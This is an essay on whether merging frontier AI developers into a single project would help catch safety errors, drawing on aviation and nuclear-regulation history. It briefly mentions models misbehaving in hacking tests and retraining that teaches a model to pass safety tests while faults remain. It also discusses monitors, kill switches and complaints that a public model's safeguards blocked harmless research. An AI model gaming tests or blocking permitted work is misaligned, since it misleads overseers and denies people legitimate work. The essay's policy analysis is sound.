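Kokotajlo's warning proved partly right. In 2026 Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to selected organisations, mostly ones whose software many people depend on, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The public could use Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards. Most outside safety researchers therefore worked without the best models. Some complained that Fable's safeguards blocked harmless research, including experiments on small models, while others did similar work without trouble.

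But restricting who can use a model harms error correction less than concealing what it can do. Anthropic announced these models, let METR test Mythos 5 before its release, and later published an account of how that model had misbehaved in hacking tests. Critics could therefore argue about Mythos, whereas nobody outside the Castle Bravo project could have argued about its fuel.

By the summer, safety researchers were debating how to keep the gap between insiders and outsiders small. Some mainly want to use the best models to speed up their own work, because a critic using last year's AI may not keep up with a company using this year's. Others want to study the models themselves. The public version is often inadequate for this, because they may need to retrain a model, examine its internal activity, or write the beginning of its answer and see how it continues. The European Union's code of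 practice for AI developers partly supports such access, calling for evaluators to have, where appropriate, the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

A company might choose outsiders it likes and call this openness. Written access policies would help, since others could see who had been refused. Kokotajlo has also suggested a much stronger rule, that the public should be able to use any model that a company's employees can use. This would end the favouritism, but it would also give criminals access to those models.

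### What a project would still need to hide

Anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and the project could not recall the copy. Even without theft, people could misuse a model that can help them attack computer networks or make weapons. A single dominant project would have less need than today's companies to hide its methods from competitors. It would be the obvious target for foreign spies, though it might be easier to guard than several companies.

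These dangers justify some kinds of secrecy much better than others. A safety case, a list of past incidents or a dissenting memo would usually be much less useful to a thief than the weights and training methods, though it might embarrass the project more. Officials who decide what to classify may find it hard to distinguish dangerous information from embarrassing information.

| Arrangement | Who looks for errors | What they can see | Main weakness |
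|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | A few dozen staff | Whatever their compartment allows | They judge their own work |
| Cleared reviewers | A small outside group | Potentially everything, including weights and training records | They may depend on the project for access and can't show the public their evidence |
| Monitored access | Thousands of researchers | The model's answers, perhaps with some retraining | Some faults won't show, and some users may misuse the model |
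| Published safety case | Anyone | What the project chooses to write | Readers can't test the claims |
| Published weights | Anyone | The whole model | Nobody can prevent misuse or recall the model |

Reviewers with security clearances are the natural compromise for a state project, because they could inspect a model's weights and training records without making them public. But there would be few of them, and a clearance is easy to withdraw. The Soviet nuclear regulator had official authority, but for years it belonged to the ministry whose reactors it was supposed to check. Reviewers would be more useful if they worked for a separate body, could report to a legislature or court, and could publish their conclusions even when the evidence stayed secret.

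The NSA's loan to Blaze was a good compromise because the agency kept its cipher classified but still let an outsider publish the flaw. But the NSA had a reason to give him access, since it wanted companies to adopt Clipper. An AI project that did not need to win customers might not offer similar access. Such a project could combine a few cleared reviewers, who would look for faults visible only from the inside, with thousands of researchers, who would try things the reviewers had not thought of. Somebody outside the project would have to choose both groups, or the project could stop inviting the people who found the most faults.

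## Would a project without competitors feel less pressure to declare its models safe?

The National Security Agency let an outsider test the Clipper chip because it needed companies to adopt the chip, so wanting customers can help expose errors. People more often blame the pursuit of customers for hiding errors. A company that fears a rival's launch has a reason to decide quickly that its own model is safe. A single dominant project would not have that reason, but it would have others, and consolidation could strengthen some of them.

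### Which pressures would go, and which would stay

When a developer with competitors delays a model, customers may switch to a rival's newer one, investors may value the company less, and the rival's launch date becomes a deadline. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Marks said that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors lead companies to keep building systems they believe could cause human extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

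Consolidation would end the fight for market share and the pressure to launch before a rival. It would end pressure from investors only if a government paid for the project. A private monopoly would still have shareholders, who might expect even more from a company with no competition.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that Congress could oversee AI more rigorously than venture capital has, and cites the success of American public institutions in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power. Those institutions produced remarkable technology, but NASA also persuaded itself to fly damaged shuttles, partly to keep to a schedule that no competitor had set. The agency in charge of nuclear power had a troubled record too.

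A foreign developer could still put pressure on a single project, even if it trailed behind. Forethought points out that if a government merges its AI companies in order to beat China, pausing at the crucial time may be politically harder, even with a longer lead. Teams inside the project could also compete for computing power or the director's approval.

A state project would have to justify its budget every year, and a president might want results before an election. Its staff would have reputations and careers to protect and only one employer to please. These pressures exist in companies too, but company managers rarely have to explain a pause to a legislature that has just funded the work.

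The most easily overlooked pressure comes from customers having no alternative supplier. If OpenAI withdraws a model today, it loses business, but most of its customers can switch to a model from Anthropic or Google with fairly little disruption. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depended on one project, it could withdraw a model without losing customers to a competitor, but those customers would have nothing comparable to use and would demand the model back.

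| Pressure | Competing companies | Single dominant project |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Strong | Gone |
| Investors | Strong | Gone if a government pays, otherwise still there |
| A rival's launch date | Strong | Gone, though internal teams may race |
| A foreign rival | Strong | Weaker if the rival is far behind, unless leaders exaggerate the threat |
| Political deadlines | Usually weak | Strong in a state project |
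| Budgets to justify | Mostly to investors | To a legislature, member governments or shareholders |
| Prestige and careers | Strong | Strong, with nowhere else to work on the best models |
| No alternative supplier | Weak | Strong once people depend on the models |

### When should a project delay?

A project deciding whether to release a model can compare the risk of releasing it with the loss from waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the release causes serious harm, *L* the size of that harm and *C* the loss from delay. The project should delay when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is above the threshold *C*/*L*.

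Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful release would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a month's delay would cause a loss of 10. If a month's work would remove the danger, the project should wait whenever the chance of harm is above 1 percent. If the staff think the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss from releasing now is 20 units, so the project should wait. If the work would remove only half of that danger, waiting would prevent an expected loss of 10 units and cause a loss of 10, so neither choice would be better.

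Pressure can raise the threshold. If a rival is about to launch and the month's delay would now cost 30 units, the threshold rises to 3 percent, and the company releases the model even though nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous it is. A company can also set its threshold too high by counting only the losses it would bear itself. If it expects to bear a tenth of the damage, it will treat *L* as 100 and accept a risk of up to 10 percent, even at the original cost of delay.

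In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that the AI race is 'betting the lives of all humanity'") reports that Anthropic would now delay only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. A single dominant project would always be in the lead, so under the same policy it would have to delay whenever it judged the risk significant, which is a point in favour of consolidation.

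But pressure can also affect that judgment. Staff who want to meet a deadline may examine worrying results more sceptically than reassuring ones, and lower their estimate of the risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent without anyone lying. Leaders may also choose who makes the estimate. If three teams would put the risk at 0.5, 2 and 5 percent, a director in a hurry can ask the most optimistic team and truthfully report that experts have approved the release.

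A project that knowingly raises its threshold for acceptable risk may still watch for the danger. If it instead lowers its estimate of the risk, it comes to believe something false about its model and has little reason to look for a fault it thinks is improbable. Removing competitors would mostly lower the threshold. It would do less to correct the estimate, because people also want to believe that a model is safe when they have spent years building it or their director has promised it to a president.

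### Testing until the model passes

A project can make a model look safer without anyone openly changing an estimate, by repeating a test until the model passes. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. A project that runs the test once has an 80 percent chance of catching the model. If it runs the test up to five times, stopping at the first pass, the chance that a dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

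The leaders may hear only about the pass, and the certificate looks the same however many attempts it took. In the earlier example of a test for hidden aims, which used the same 20 percent figure, passing a single test cut the risk that the model was dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent. At least one pass in five attempts would cut it only to about 7 percent.

The figure of 67 percent holds only if the attempts are independent. If a model passes because of luck in that day's questions, each new attempt gives it another chance to be lucky. If the test always misses one kind of fault, repeating it makes no difference, and the figure stays at 20 percent. Real tests are probably somewhere in between. Staff may also retrain the model between attempts, which is meant to fix the fault but can instead teach the model to pass the test while the fault remains.

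A project can protect itself by deciding in advance how many attempts it will make and reporting all of them. It could also demand five passes out of five. If the attempts were independent, a dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing each test would then get through only 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). But a safe model that passes each test 95 percent of the time would fail at least once 23 percent of the time. A project without rivals could more easily tolerate those false alarms. It would also have time for more attempts, but these would help only if it didn't stop at the first pass.

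### The Nimrod and its safety case

The Royal Air Force had no commercial competitor when it lost Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct beside one of the tanks. The duct had been a danger for decades, and later modifications, including the equipment for refuelling in flight, had increased that danger.

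The Ministry of Defence had already paid for a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that should have found the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's own Nimrod team drew it up between 2001 and 2005. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review for the government, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who produced the safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this.

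Haddon-Cave reported that BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

The failure came at the first step. The safety case was meant to identify hazards, but the people who wrote it did not expect to find any. In the decision rule's terms, they had settled on a low *p* before they started. A rival air force would not have helped much, because it would have had no reason to inspect British fuel pipes, but an adviser who read the reports might have helped.

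Haddon-Cave did find outside pressure, but it came from the budget. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry reorganised its support for aircraft and set out to cut costs by 20 percent, and its attention shifted from airworthiness to financial targets. The Nimrod's replacement was also years late, so the RAF had to keep the old aircraft flying. BAE's customer expected good news, and BAE gave it a document that contained good news. BAE had a commercial motive, because it wanted to complete a contract, but it was not hurrying to beat another manufacturer.

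An AI project could easily repeat this. People who had already used the model for months without a disaster would write its safety case. METR has criticised Anthropic's written case for low risk as inadequate, while agreeing with its conclusion. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename its safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers. This would be a small change, but the title would no longer presume that the system is safe.

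### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

From 1954, the law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission a conflict of interest by making it responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and ensuring that the industry's reactors were safe. The Commission's leaders wanted America to stay ahead of other countries in peaceful nuclear technology, and they had told Congress and the public that it had a great future.

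In 1956 a group of companies applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the committee's report private. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring such reports to be public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was harmed.

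A larger dispute began with small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970. Power reactors had emergency systems to flood the core with water if a pipe broke. In the tests, steam pressure kept the water from reaching the mock core, and most of it flowed out through the break. J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the agency that now regulates American reactors, write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) that the commission first tried to settle the matter with temporary rules. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own scientists doubted the evidence behind those rules. The commission tightened them at the end of 1973.

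In both disputes the commission's experts noticed and reported the problem, but its leaders did not accept what they reported. Competition between reactor manufacturers did not help, because they all relied on similar cooling systems and none would have gained by frightening the public about them. The commission needed a separate regulator. In 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an agency for energy research.

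Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission was only partly successful. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited many of the agency's staff. A state AI project would start with a worse conflict of interest, because it would be judging models it had built itself, while the Atomic Energy Commission mostly licensed civilian reactors owned by others. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating these roles from the start, with one team estimating the probability of catastrophe at each stage and another managing the risks. A board with legal authority from Congress could then refuse to let the project train a new model.

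### How competition pushed Boeing the same way

The Nimrod and the Atomic Energy Commission show that an organisation can persuade itself that something is safe without pressure from a competitor, though they don't show that competition is harmless. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The following July, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing gave up the idea of designing a new plane and put larger engines on its existing 737.

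The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed the training. This gave Boeing a reason to describe MCAS as a minor change.

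Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

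The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Like the optimistic team in the example above, they made the estimate for an employer that wanted it to be low. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA also had trouble acting on its own estimate. In December 2018, its analysts calculated that, without a fix, the fault might cause 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash happened three months later.

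People at Boeing noticed the error, at least in the simulator, but the later steps of reporting and accepting it failed. Airbus could not have corrected the error because it had no access to Boeing's software, and its success added to the pressure on Boeing. Regulators in other countries provided the check that worked. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most of the world had done the same. A single AI project could have several independent regulators even without competitors, if more than one government had the power to stop it.

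These three cases are well known because the safety judgments went wrong, so they can't show whether competition usually makes such judgments better or worse. They show that pressure from a budget, a promotional mission or a rival can lead to a low estimate of risk.

### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build superhuman AI.

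Coxon's testimony about competition is direct, but weaker than the headlines suggested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it to happen, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had been at the company for only four months, but he left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

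Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superhuman AI, though he considered the risk from current models low.

David Robinson's criticism, published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, was mainly about OpenAI's habits. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches in three and a half years, so he had seen much more of the process than Coxon had at Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI finds problems after release and then improves its safeguards, which Robinson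 said "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* ("OpenAI's 'veteran of 12 reigns' resigns in protest") summarises his essay. Robinson had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also described a training run that continued for two and a half hours after a monitoring system raised an alarm, until someone stopped it by hand. He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company.

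OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had some evidence for this, having stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that in the week of Robinson's essay, the company also shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. OpenAI said it was also tightening security, improving monitoring and working more with outside testers. So a company can accept a delay even with close competitors, although both decisions followed a summer of embarrassing incidents.

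### Which complaints would remain, and where would dissenters go?

Consolidation would answer part of Coxon's main complaint about Anthropic, because the merged project would have no domestic rival to race. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, and a merger would end only the paranoia about OpenAI. A public project would also meet his objection that private companies should not decide alone, but a private monopoly would make that problem worse.

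Most of Robinson's complaints would still apply to a project without competitors. A merged project might adopt trial and error from whichever company supplied its managers. A state project could more easily recruit people who had run reactors or certified aircraft, and it would have fewer launches to rush. But an alarm that nobody acts on for two and a half hours is just as dangerous in a monopoly. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning superhuman AI would also still be true, though the project might have more time to find one.

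Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious, and left the industry when Anthropic disappointed him. Researchers at a single project would have no competitor to move to. The project would also have one less reason to listen to them, because driving out a good researcher would not risk strengthening a competitor. Its staff could still threaten to leave together, and that threat would be serious if few people in the world could replace them.

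Robinson could take his case to a magazine, but someone in a classified project might go to prison for doing so. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends a formal channel that has to resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative who argues the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause. The law would protect people who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, which is a lower standard than proving that a specific danger exists.

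These protections would be better than those most AI researchers have now, but the project or its government would control nearly all of them. Forethought notes that such safeguards are matters of policy, which a powerful project could reverse, whereas competitors restrain a company without its consent. A dissenter would be safer with a right to go to a body the project could not dismiss, such as a court, a legislative committee with security clearances or, in an international project, another member government. That body would also need technical advisers who did not hope to work for the project, and they might be hard to find if the project employed nearly everyone in the field.

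## How could consolidation improve error correction?

If dissenters had no other project to join, a single dominant project would depend heavily on its own ability to find mistakes. Supporters of consolidation think such a project would find them better than today's companies do, mainly because it would have time to stop and look for them.

### Time to investigate

A single dominant project could decide on its own to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026) argued for this slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that the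 industry might soon need to slow down, but no company could risk doing so alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

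Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes that win more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

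The table applies the model's formulas to teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a moderate spread of capability (*μ* = 2).

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how rivals are doing usually makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees someone close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Armstrong and colleagues still generally recommend encouraging teams to merge.

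The result about information is a reason to be careful about sharing how good a company's next AI model will be. Companies can tell one another how a model went wrong while saying little about the next one's abilities, so the result is compatible with the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents of its own.

A more serious limitation is that the teams in the model know exactly how safe they are. A lone team gains nothing by neglecting safety, so it chooses complete safety and never has a disaster. A real project might believe that its *s* was 1 when it was 0.8, and it would cause a disaster one time in five even without rivals. We can't learn from the model whether extra time would help the project discover its mistake.

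### Would a merger end the race?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought accept that one Western project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them.

Merging American AI projects could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling their computing power could lengthen it, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do it faster. Bureaucracy could slow the Americans down, and so could a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Suppose pooling would stretch the American lead from six months to twelve. If China's response won back eight months, the lead would shrink to four, and the merged project would have less time to pause than the separate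 companies would have had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race. They therefore find it implausible that the other side will race whatever happens, though people who favour racing often assume this and conclude that holding back only means losing. A merger that a president announced as a way to beat China would be a very clear provocation.

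Competition can also reward safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to create this kind of "race to the top". His call for a slower pace suggests that he no longer thinks such a race is enough, and customers can rarely tell whether a model has a hidden fault. Still, a merger would remove these incentives as well as the pressure to rush.

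Extra time is also more useful at some points than at others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they describe one argument for it, which is that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so a pause slows them down too. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's plan for an international project, would therefore save most of the delay until AI systems can do research themselves, when he expects far more safety work to be possible. That makes sense if the project can trust or at least control those systems, but whether it can is part of what it would be trying to find out.

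### Pooling people, computing power and thresholds

A merged project's safety researchers could examine every frontier model. Companies now keep their models and records separate, so Anthropic's researchers, for example, can't retrain Google's models or search OpenAI's incident logs.

The project could also avoid duplicating work. Suppose five companies each use 100 units of computing power to train similar models and another 5 units for safety research. A merged project that trained one such model would have 425 units left. But it might prefer to train a model five times as large, which would leave 25 units, the same total the five companies use for safety now. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill wants training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. He would accept getting AGI earlier in exchange for a lead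 long enough to slow down at dangerous moments. Pooling would help error correction only if the project's leaders used the lead to slow down at those moments.

One project could also have one set of rules about when to test and pause. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, compared the companies' frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's called for new tests each time a model's "effective compute" doubled, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If it grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

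A project without competitors could adopt the strictest of these rules without losing customers to a developer with a looser one. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that staff report a capability well before it reaches the level that would require a pause, so that leaders have some warning. However, if a common threshold is set in the wrong place, the error applies everywhere.

### Could separate companies slow down together?

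Companies could share incident data and agree on thresholds without merging, but American antitrust law may get in the way. A legal analysis in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. It quotes one leading company as saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The danger became concrete after Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, and they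 want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement by senior employees, which described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs are using the employees' account of that pressure as evidence that the companies illegally coordinated in response to it.

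They object to private agreements, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer argues that leaving safety to private agreements could itself be deadly. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work did not need to wait for one. Among other critics, Hanley and Rao (2026) call Amodei's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to structure safety talks.

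Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about the next meeting with a competitor. A single project wouldn't have this difficulty, because it could pause its own work without a rival's agreement. But the companies would first have to merge, and Hadshar and Davidson note that the law strongly discourages monopolies. A merger would probably need a government's help, and a government willing to permit a monopoly could permit a joint pause instead. The better argument for merging is that a pause among separate companies needs inspectors to catch cheating. A single project's leaders could enforce a pause themselves, though they too would need to know what their teams were doing.

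### Fewer chances of disaster

Some supporters of consolidation compare building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which a few balls are deadly. They want as few draws as possible, even if developers aren't racing each other.

Suppose five projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of making a catastrophic alignment error that nobody detects in time. The chance that at least one of them makes such an error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A single project would be safer on this count if its own chance of such an error were below about 23 percent, which is more than four times the chance for each of the five.

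This calculation assumes that the five projects' errors are independent. If all five would make the same mistake, the total risk is only 5 percent, and merging the projects would not reduce it. The calculation also counts the risk once per project, although each new dangerous model carries its own risk. A single project that built five generations of dangerous models, each with an independent 5 percent risk, would face the same 23 percent total.

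The urn argument also assumes that one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe. Its supporters think a misaligned AI could do catastrophic harm much more easily than aligned ones could prevent it, so having a good AI three months before a bad one would offer little protection. If they're wrong, well-behaved models from other projects might help contain the bad one, and a single project would have no such help.

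More projects also mean more chances of a useful discovery. Suppose each project has a 20 percent chance of running an experiment that convinces everyone that ordinary training methods produce dangerous aims. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), and all five could act on the result if they learned of it. At present this benefit may outweigh the added risk from having more projects, since one company's faulty model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The added risk would matter relatively more as models became more powerful.

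Finally, the 5 percent figure could change with the number of projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. If racing raised each company's chance of failure to 8 percent, five companies would have a 34 percent chance of at least one failure. If a single project became complacent without rivals and its chance of failure rose to 25 percent, it would be more dangerous than five careful companies at 5 percent each. Even so, if errors are mostly independent, opponents of consolidation need to show that a single project would be several times worse at avoiding or catching them.

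### Fewer places to steal from

A developer can't recall a stolen model, so it can't correct errors in the stolen copy. The thief might also run the model without understanding its known faults, or might catch up with the developer and force it to hurry.

If several companies have equally good models, a thief needs to defeat the security of only one. If three companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of losing their model, the chance of at least one theft would be 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). A single project could spend more on its defences and would probably have help from the government's best security experts.

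A single project would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson warn that spies might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. If it were very large, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not security experts.

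They think consolidation is more likely to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. Stopping minor thieves would still help, because each new group running a stolen model is another that could fail to notice what is wrong with it.

### When extra checks backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites, as many Americans wanted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. Opponents of consolidation often see rival AI projects as extra safety checks, much as those Americans saw extra guards.

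Sagan gave three reasons why adding backups can make a system less safe. First, the extra components can share a fault or introduce one that disables everything. A second aircraft engine protects against the first one stopping but could itself catch fire, and an extra guard might be working for the attackers. Second, people may shirk because they expect someone else to do the job. Third, people who feel safer may take more risks.

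Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them.

How much this matters depends on how quickly people slack off as more are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, starts from his example, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then assumes a slower decline, in which each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

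| Number of guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's gentler assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard slightly harms security, and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under Bunn's assumption, extra guards help up to the fifth and do little harm after that. Nobody had public data showing which assumption was closer to the truth. Bunn also noted that a larger force can require people to always work in pairs, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a disaster.

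*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test Sagan's reasons why adding guards can backfire. Insider threats made extra guards backfire, because the number of guards grew faster than managers' ability to vet them. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Greater risk-taking alone did not make extra guards backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders.

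AI companies have similar problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on Irregular's misconfigured test environments, so the two companies did not provide independent checks. A company might also test a model less thoroughly because it expects METR to test it too, or release a riskier model because it trusts its monitors.

This weakens the case against consolidation but gives little reason to favor it. Guards at a nuclear plant all protect the same thing, while each AI company mainly tests its own models, so Google's care gives OpenAI little reason to slack off. Shirking seems more likely among a dozen review teams inside one project, all checking the same model for the same director. Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure how guards perform in forces of different sizes. An AI project could similarly plant known faults in a model and see whether a fifth review team finds any that the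 first four missed.

### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill tentatively thinks that an international project is the best feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. He expects it to reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment than regulated private companies would. It might also have a longer lead than an American government project, because several countries would contribute. Unlike in an American project, no single country could do as it liked.

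The founders would be the United States, its four closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Deploying a model would require at least six of these nine countries to agree, in addition to the two-thirds majority of votes. Each founding country's leaders would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Forethought presents the switches mainly as a way to stop the United States from seizing control.

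The governments could also help with the last two steps of error correction. If the director dismissed a warning, another government could take it seriously and stop the computers. But the power to stop the computers wouldn't help anyone notice a fault. If all nine governments read the same reassuring report from the same staff, they would probably vote the same way, so each would need its own experts with access to the model.

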